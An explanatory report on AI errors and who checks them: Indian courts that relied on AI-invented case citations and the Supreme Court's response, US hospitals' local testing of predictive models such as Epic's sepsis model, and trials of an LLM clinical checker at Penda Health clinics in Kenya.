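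The defendants' lawyer told the High Court that neither the citations nor the party names led to a real case, and the High Court asked the judge to explain. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the four references it displayed. After the High Court asked, she searched the law journals and official databases and found none of them. Her explanation appears in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026). Indian Kanoon, a free case-law database, mistakenly filed the judgment under the name of an English case that the judgment quotes. A citation checker that compared party names against this database could report the real judgment as suspect.

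Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari accepted the explanation and urged trial judges to be careful with AI. He left the order in place on 21 January 2026 because he thought it was legally correct.

The defendants appealed to the Supreme Court of India. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), an order of 27 February, Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe declared that basing a decision on invented judgments was "misconduct", not a mere error. They barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being, called on the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist them. No final ruling in the appeal is known. Four months later, the same two justices answered the general question in a case about a company's debts. Under the rule they set in that case, the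 Vijayawada order would have to be set aside.

### Six authorities, none of them sound

The National Company Law Tribunal decides corporate insolvency cases in India, and a separate tribunal hears appeals. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loans.

When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the tribunal's Mumbai bench to open insolvency proceedings against Essel as guarantor. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024.

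Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that the bank had given up the guarantee by not mentioning it when renewing the loan in 2017. The appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025, mainly because a clause in the guarantee kept it in force after a merger. In summarising the lower tribunal's reasoning, the appellate tribunal repeated the six decisions cited there, with no sign that anyone had looked them up.

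At the Supreme Court of India, Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, began by saying that the authorities were fake. The justices checked each one themselves and set out the results in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026).

| Decision cited | What the justices found | Simplest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | Does not exist | Look up the citation |
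| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | Does not exist | Look up the citation |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | Does not exist | Look up the citation |
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The citation belongs to M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki, and the paragraph is invented | Compare the party names |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Real case, invented paragraph | Search the judgment |
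| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Real case, invented paragraph | Search the judgment |

A full check would have meant opening long judgments to look for missing paragraphs, but a spot check would probably have been enough. Looking up the citation and comparing the names exposes four of the six. An appeal judge who checked two of the six at random would have had a 14 in 15 chance of picking at least one of those four. Spot checks work less well when fakes are rare. If one of ten citations is invented, checking two finds it only a fifth of the time.

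The bank filed an affidavit stating that its lawyers had not cited these decisions and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, and the judgment contains no explanation from the tribunal's members like the one the Vijayawada judge gave. If the affidavit is right, nobody outside the tribunal could have checked the citations before it issued its order. Singh's side could first have checked them when it read the order, and the Supreme Court of India's account of the first appeal mentions no complaint about them.

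The justices partly excused the appellate tribunal, saying that courts trust lawyers to cite real precedents and would struggle to verify every one. But according to the bank, no lawyer supplied the citations. The appellate tribunal seems instead to have relied heavily on the tribunal it was supposed to be reviewing.

### Should the decision stand?

The Andhra Pradesh High Court held that invented citations were no reason to cancel the trial judge's order unless they had led her to the wrong law or the wrong result. Tilhari then found two real Supreme Court decisions that supported her view that a commissioner's report is evidence a court may weigh but need not follow. The defendants could still challenge the report at trial, so in his view the order had not harmed them.

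The Supreme Court of India rejected that approach in July. The justices held that a decision relying on even "an iota" of invented precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome. They compared such material to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

The High Court's test has considerable merit. Cancelling a correct order usually produces the same order again, after more delay and legal fees. It also penalises the winning side, which may have done nothing wrong. By its own account, the bank had cited no fake cases, yet it lost an order it had held for 22 months.

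A correct result does not show that the judge reasoned properly. A judge who believes that the Supreme Court has settled a point four times has little reason to think hard about the losing side's argument. If an appeal court then supplies better reasons, the loser has never had a first hearing based on real law. The High Court's test also gives a careless judge little reason to change, since the order survives whenever somebody more senior can find a proper basis for it.

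The strict rule gives losing parties a strong motive to check every citation, which adds a layer of review that the courts don't have to pay for, but only people who can afford an appeal benefit from it. The rule also gives a party with a weak case a way to start again, and the judgment contains no exception for a litigant who supplied the fake citation or noticed it early and kept quiet. California's judges dealt with that last problem by holding that Torres had forfeited the complaint.

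An appeal court could avoid some of the waste by itself deciding a question afresh when the answer depends only on law or on a document everybody has. The meaning of the guarantee clause looks like such a question. Lawyers for both sides argued the merits before the Supreme Court, but the justices expressed no opinion on them and sent the case back.

### What starting again costs

The tribunal registered the bank's application in 2023. After almost three years of litigation, a tribunal must again decide whether to open insolvency proceedings. The Supreme Court asked for a ruling within two weeks if possible and told the parties to leave matters as they stood until then. When a higher court cancels an order, most litigants cannot count on the Supreme Court to request a new ruling this quickly.

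Another pair of justices applied the rule in September to a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees. A customs officer in Surat had imposed it on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown, and the Gujarat High Court had upheld it. In the Supreme Court of India's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), the justices checked the authorities the officer had cited and found that some did not exist and others did not support the points they were cited for. They cancelled the penalty without considering whether Gadiya owed it, and the government's lawyer did not oppose this. A different officer of the same rank must decide the matter again.

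Gadiya's case extends the strict rule to officials outside the courts. Sending it to a different officer also addresses a weakness in the Pooja Ramesh Singh order, which returned that case to the tribunal without requiring different members to hear it. People who have already decided a case may well reach the same conclusion again and support it with better citations.

The consequences for the people who introduce the fakes are less clear. In February the Supreme Court called a judge's reliance on them misconduct. In July it used that word only for lawyers and called the same conduct by a judge "a serious lapse". It also told the Bar Council to draw up guidance and penalties for lawyers, although according to the bank no lawyer had caused the problem. In Gadiya's case the justices left any discipline to the officer's superiors.

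### What judges have to check with

India's trial courts have more than 40 million pending cases and roughly 20,000 judges, or about 2,000 cases per judge. Across all courts, the country has about 15 judges per million people, according to the *India Justice Report 2025*, by a group of civil-society organisations. The government's Law Commission recommended 50 per million in 1987. Chambers and Partners' figure of over 93,000 pending matters for March 2026 appears to cover only the Supreme Court.

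Trial judges also generally work without law clerks, who could help check citations. The Andhra Pradesh judgment quotes an English ruling from a case where a judge's assistant checked 45 citations in one side's papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist.

Neither the Vijayawada judge nor the Supreme Court attributed the errors to overwork. The judge's explanation suggests inexperience. She had access to databases good enough to show that the four cases were missing, and she used them when the High Court asked. At two minutes each, the look-ups would have taken eight minutes. She seems not to have known that an AI tool can invent a judgment, a gap in expertise that a short warning might have filled.

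Reviewers who were better placed to catch errors made similar mistakes. The appellate tribunal and the Gujarat High Court both upheld decisions that contained fake judgments. The Supreme Court of India cites the case of Pinsent Masons, a prominent British law firm, where a junior associate accepted an invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners missed it. Fake judgments have also reached the Supreme Court's own files. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the court criticised a lawyer who tried to blame the clients for a suspect compilation of judgments.

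These examples weaken the claim that such errors get through mainly where there is the least capacity to check. They are also a biased sample, because in all three Indian decisions the losing side raised the problem on appeal. A diamond trader facing a penalty of billions of rupees will pay someone to read the citations, but a tenant who loses in a district court may never appeal. Nobody appears to have checked a random sample of trial court orders to see how many contain invented cases.

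### A duty to verify

Kerala's High Court issued a policy on AI for the state's trial courts in July 2025, a month before the Vijayawada order, but the policy did not apply in Andhra Pradesh. It bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decisions, limits them to approved tools and requires them to verify the results, including citations. It also provides for training and a record of each use.

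The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June, would cover every court and tribunal in the country. They were still unfinished in September, as the justices noted in Gadiya's case. Narasimha, who sat on both main cases, heads the committee that prepared the draft, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*.

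Under the draft, judges must take reasonable care to verify AI output and cannot blame a hallucination for a bad decision, but the officer responsible for a tool's use may skip verification by recording the reasons in writing. That exception is hard to reconcile with the strict rule, which the Supreme Court announced a month after publishing the draft. A busy judge could lawfully skip the check, citing lack of time, and then have the whole decision cancelled over one invented case.

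The disclosure requirement looks more useful. Courts would have to declare their own use of AI, including for legal research and drafting, and parties would have to certify theirs. If the Mumbai tribunal had attached such a declaration, Singh's lawyers and the appellate tribunal would have had a reason to look up the six decisions in 2024 or 2025. Disclosure takes a judge far less time than verification, though a judge who doesn't recognise a search tool as AI won't declare it.

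To help judges, the draft also permits the use of AI to verify citations, subject to written approval, and provides for an authority to manage verification tools and standards. Training would have to reach district courts, allow for India's many languages and cover hallucinations. NLU Jodhpur, a law university that commented on the draft, lists two existing court research tools, LegRAA and SUPACE. But the draft sets no budget or target for research staff, leaving a committee to work out the funding needs later.

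A duty to verify would probably have helped the Vijayawada judge, who had the means to check but did not know she needed to. It would do much less for a judge who has the same databases but no time to use them. Software that looks up every citation before an order goes out would help that judge more, and it would have flagged at least three of the Mumbai tribunal's six authorities. Each High Court's chief justice would decide when the regulations take effect in that court's area, and could bring different provisions into force on different dates. Trial judges in some states could therefore come under the duty before they get the training and tools.

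## US hospitals: who tests a predictive model on their own patients

A nurse who doubts a computer's warning that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can't look up the answer the way a judge can look up a citation, because the illness may not have started. The nurse can examine the patient, but one patient reveals very little about how reliable the warnings are. To find that out, somebody has to follow thousands of patients and count how often the warnings were right.

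The warnings come from predictive models, which US hospitals used long before LLMs. A predictive model calculates the chance of an event such as sepsis, a fall or a missed appointment from data in the patient's electronic record. The sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records systems, uses data including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medicines. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and any score above it can trigger an alert.

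Local evaluation means testing a model on data from the hospital that will use it. The safest way is to run the model for some months without showing staff its scores, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital can then choose a threshold or decide against using the model.

### Why a model can work on average and fail in one hospital

Patients and their records differ between hospitals. Large referral hospitals see more sepsis that begins during a long stay, which is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. The current version of Epic's model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, and some hospitals get blood counts done faster than others. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that between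 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four health systems began before then.

Disease rates matter even if everything else stays the same. A model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Neither tells a nurse how likely an alert is to be true, which also depends on how common the condition is:

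share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ (sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate))

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's current model silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one north-eastern health system. At one threshold, the model flagged 82.4% of patients with sepsis and 19.3% of the rest. Sepsis occurred in 3.9% of visits to the academic hospitals, 2.3% at the community hospitals and 0.9% at the two critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small and mostly remote hospitals. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to all three rates.

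| Per 10,000 visits | Academic | Community | Critical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 390 | 230 | 90 |
| True alerts | 321 | 190 | 74 |
| False alerts | 1,855 | 1,886 | 1,913 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14.8% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 69 | 40 | 16 |

Staff would investigate about seven alerts for each real case at the academic hospitals and about 27 at the critical access hospitals. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless measured almost the same AUROC, the measure vendors usually report, at the academic hospitals (0.88) and the critical access ones (0.89). The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision averaged over all thresholds, which unlike the AUROC depends on the disease rate, was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and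 0.12 at the critical access ones.

The smallest hospitals would also miss the fewest cases, because they have fewer of them. Their problem is false alarms, which can cause needless tests and antibiotics and lead staff to dismiss alerts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed cases, and hospitals need local data to choose one sensibly.

### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

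Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations that found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. About 6.6% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so the model missed roughly 1,700 of 2,500 cases and raised false alarms in about 6,100 other hospitalisations. Doctors may well have recognised many of the missed cases.

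Clinicians could hardly have discovered this at the bedside, but Michigan had the researchers and data to test the model across thousands of patients.

One likely cause of the gap between the vendor's figures and Michigan's is that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. When a later Michigan study counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

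Other hospitals got different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of the first version at 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites belonged to one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. But some outside tests have matched the vendor's best figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the full range at 0.47 to 0.83.

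Some of this spread probably comes from differing definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Neither Michigan's 0.63 nor Epic's 0.83 is therefore a fixed property of the model, and two hospitals can compare their results only if they defined sepsis the same way.

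In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

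Even after local training, the score needed to catch that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so each hospital still needed to test the model on its own patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's.

The new version did worst at the two sites that were purely referral centres, Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University. It did best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital, meaning one that serves many poor and uninsured patients. In the nine-hospital network, the old version similarly had its lowest AUROCs at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. These results don't fit the idea that AI performs worst in the hospitals with the least money. Wong and colleagues suggest that referral centres have more complicated patients, whose sepsis is harder to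 predict. However, MetroHealth has its own research centre for clinical informatics, so it is not a good example of a hospital that cannot test.

Training the model locally is also difficult for a small hospital, even one with a good statistician. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The two critical access hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months. At half that volume, a single hospital would need almost three years to collect enough.

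The shortage of cases also limits testing. The two hospitals had 102 sepsis cases in that time, or about 51 each. With 51 cases, an estimate that the model catches 82% of them could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Hiring more people would not give these hospitals the evidence they need to check the model.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

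### Which hospitals test

The most widely quoted figures on local evaluation come from a January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, who analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, according to McDill (2025) in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Among the users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, which here means that a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others.

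Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 79% had models from the vendor of their records system and 24% used only those, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models, probably because building and testing take the same skills. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in multi-hospital systems were also more likely to test them. Critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use models at all.

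The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team suggested for why some hospitals don't test. Some may lack the money or skills, some may underestimate the possible harm, and some may believe that nobody requires testing.

The federal office for health information technology, ONC, funds the survey and published its own analysis of the 2023 and 2024 rounds in September 2025. The analysis separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy (63% in 2023) from those that tested only some or a few (another 17%). Nong's 61% is close to the first figure, so it seems to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and some of the other 39% may have tested a few.

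By 2024 the share of hospitals that tested most of their models had risen to 71%, but the improvement came from hospitals in larger systems, where the share rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%, a change that could be chance, since fewer than 200 independent hospitals with models answered. The gap in bias testing was similar in 2024, at 62% of hospitals in systems and 31% of independent hospitals.

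These percentages cover only hospitals that use models. The last column below multiplies them by the share of hospitals that use models, which gives a better idea of how common untested models are. The other figures are ONC's for 2024.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive models | Users that tested most models for accuracy | All hospitals that use models without reporting such testing |
|---|---|---|---|
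| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 21% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 22% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 21% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 25% |

The difference between weak and strong hospitals almost disappears. Independent hospitals are far less likely to test their models, but also far less likely to have any. In 2023 the same calculation gives 17% for independent hospitals and 28% for system members. Because large hospitals treat many more patients, they probably account for most of the patients scored by poorly tested models. This counts against the claim that errors cause harm mainly where the capacity to check is lowest, at least in terms of exposure.

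But the survey may overstate how many hospitals in health systems test models on their own patients, because it asked whether anyone had evaluated the models "using data from your hospital or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer yes even if all the testing took place at the system's flagship hospital. Even a test on data pooled across the system would be a poor measure of how well a model works at a small hospital. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the two critical access hospitals supplied under 6% of the visits, so the system-wide average would have been much the same if the model had been useless there.

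The answers also came from whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, and 15% of these respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. Since 82% reported at least some testing, only about 3% can have reported none. Those who didn't know may work in hospitals where another department tests the models, or where nobody does.

A newer survey reports how many hospitals use AI but does not update the testing rates. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in 2025. This is not comparable with ONC's 71% for 2024 because it includes models that run outside the records system. The survey also found that 77% used generative AI, which includes LLMs. Hospitals used it most often to write notes from recordings of appointments, and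 about a third used it to draft discharge summaries.

Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive models, but their use of generative AI did not differ significantly. Low use may therefore give small hospitals less protection from AI errors in future, though independent hospitals still lagged in using both technologies. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that about a third of hospitals with predictive models in 2024 did not test most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after introduction. Yet 28% of those hospitals already had generative AI built into their records system.

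### Whether untested models harm patients

None of these surveys followed patients. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that the findings do not point to major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality staff and lawyers who focus on the safety of care. She was more worried about scheduling and billing models, which get less scrutiny. Her study found that hospitals were less likely to test them.

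Records software at the University of California, San Francisco's health system could predict which patients would miss an appointment and double-book their slots, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The prediction drew on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. Staff decided against double-booking and offered patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed the problem, since the software's predictions about who tends to miss appointments could have been accurate.

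To show that a lack of local evaluation harms patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes at hospitals that tested a model with outcomes at hospitals that used it untested, and account for the fact that hospitals that test tend to be richer. Neither Nong's team nor ONC attempted this. Wong's team and Dutta's team measured how well the sepsis model predicts, and both say its effect on patients needs further study.

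Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found that Epic's model may have improved patients' outcomes. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. The alerts may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived. That would be surveillance bias again, this time making the model look better than it is. If the benefit was real, the model saved lives at this hospital despite its poor record elsewhere, so a disappointing local test would not prove that a model does harm.

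Ordinary incident reports are unlikely to settle the question. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals' safety reports can record an injury but usually don't preserve the model's version, its inputs or what the user saw. It proposes that hospitals review AI failures case by case, as surgeons review deaths and complications. The review group would include specialists in clinical informatics and patient safety, whom a 20-bed hospital may not employ.

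The firmest conclusion is that independent hospitals are much less likely to know how well their models work. It is still unknown whether their patients fare worse as a result. Nong describes poorer hospitals as facing a bad choice between using tools they can't validate and going without tools that might help their patients.

### Help for hospitals that cannot test

A federal rule issued in 2024 requires developers of certified records software to give hospitals information for judging the AI tools in it, including administrative tools such as those for scheduling. The rule took effect in January 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Nong considers it an important first step because a hospital needs to know how a vendor designed a model and whether the patients in the training data resemble its own.

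A small hospital can estimate what share of alerts will be true by putting the vendor's sensitivity and specificity and the hospital's own disease rate into the formula above. The calculation takes a few minutes and doesn't require a data scientist. For a critical access hospital, it would show that most alerts are likely to be false. But it assumes that the vendor's figures hold locally, which they did not at Michigan. A hospital can therefore use disclosed figures to reject an obviously unsuitable model, but not to confirm that a more promising one works.

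Federal policy on AI has also been unstable. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in the same month that the disclosure rule took effect. Rescinding the order did not repeal the rule, which is a separate regulation, but an administration can withdraw regulations too. A hospital that relies on disclosure instead of running its own tests depends on the rule staying in force.

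Hospitals can also get written guidance. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) advises them to evaluate models continuously and to standardise their measurements and documentation. The government's SAFER Guides, which cover records systems, recommend evaluating a model before use, writing policies, training staff and monitoring the model afterwards. This guidance can help a hospital decide what its analysts should do, but hospitals without analysts have nobody to assign the tasks to.

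Outside experts could do some of that work. Nong suggests as a precedent the regional extension centres, which the federal government set up to help doctors and hospitals install electronic records. Staff from a similar centre could run a model silently at a small hospital, analyse the results and recommend a threshold, then move on to the next. Richwine and colleagues mention two existing efforts that might provide some of this help. The Health AI Partnership has a network of sites working on how to put AI into practice, and the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could pay for rural hospitals to build their skills.

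A shared service could also address the shortage of patients. Ten critical access hospitals as busy as the two that Dutta and colleagues studied would together reach Epic's recommended 35,000 visits in about three and a half months. The result would still be an average over ten hospitals, but those hospitals would probably have more in common with one another than with a teaching hospital. They would need compatible records systems and a single definition of sepsis. They would also have to share patients' data lawfully, or run the same analysis separately and pool only the results, as the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did.

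## Kenya: an AI checker in clinics without senior doctors

Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI system to check its clinicians' work, whereas in the courts and hospitals described so far, people check the AI's output. Penda's clinicians often have no senior doctor to ask for a second opinion. In early 2025, Penda began having an LLM read some clinicians' notes during each visit and warn them about possible mistakes. If the warnings help, AI is adding a layer of review in the kind of place where, according to the claim, it will do the most damage.

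Korom and Kiptinness argued for such tools in *Primary care in Kenya* in 2022, before Penda had an LLM. Clinicians in well-resourced hospitals are mostly specialists who already perform well, so software adds little and can easily get in their way. Penda's clinicians are less specialised and treat all kinds of conditions. They make more mistakes, so a checker can catch more.

These clinicians are clinical officers, who do much of the work in Kenya that family doctors do elsewhere. After three years of study and a one-year supervised internship, they diagnose and prescribe on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or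 six patients an hour.

### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' electronic records. Whenever a clinician fills in a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). It also sends instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines, Penda's own procedures and sample answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

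A green tick means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for problems that could endanger the patient, opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the decision as it is.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but did not mention the clear signs of anaemia in the patient's blood test. After an alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Njeri saw a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold, until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

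AI Consult could raise that alert only because the baby's heart rate was in the record. It reads what the clinician types, so it can't flag a symptom that nobody asked about. This makes the two layers partly dependent, because a careless examination leads to both the clinician's error and a record with nothing in it to trigger an alert.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because two digits were swapped in the size of the AI group.

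To count errors, OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know that any of the clinicians had used an AI tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically important error. The main comparison covers visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates in the table are calculated from two figures that Korom and colleagues report: the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

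| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about half of them. Either care at Penda was poor or the raters were strict. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions.

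The physicians also often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes any single rating unreliable, but it probably did not create the difference between the groups, because the raters did not know which group each visit came from.

A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the visits from the notes, and AI Consult changes how clinicians write notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who records a question that others ask but don't write down will look more careful without being so. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians whose notes an LLM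 checks all day may learn to write notes that an LLM rates highly.

Patients reported little difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be misleading about the quality of care here. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, perhaps because they had got the prescription they came for.

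OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. In March 2026, the Kenyan surgeon Okumu warned in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating before the evidence was complete.

### A trial with two answers

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed patients for 14 days. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment was counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level,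 or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which reported events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). In these raw figures, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

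Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss why the two results point in opposite directions. The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinicians see many more people than others. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw a clinician without the tool and 1,088 saw one with it. If failures were more common at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the AI group would have more of them. The table illustrates this effect with invented numbers for two clinics, assuming the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each.

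| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row because three quarters of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion, largely by comparing patients within the same clinic. A few busy clinicians with many failures could distort the raw totals in the same way, so the researchers' model also allows for differences between clinicians.

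The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still inconclusive, with an interval running from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and it recorded only 196 failures. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because a model of this type pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

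The design may also have hidden some benefit. The trial started four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had found signs that users learned from it. In the AI group, the share of visits with a red first verdict fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Also, a heart defect like the one Njeri found might not cause trouble within 14 days, and the trial would then not have counted missing it as a failure.

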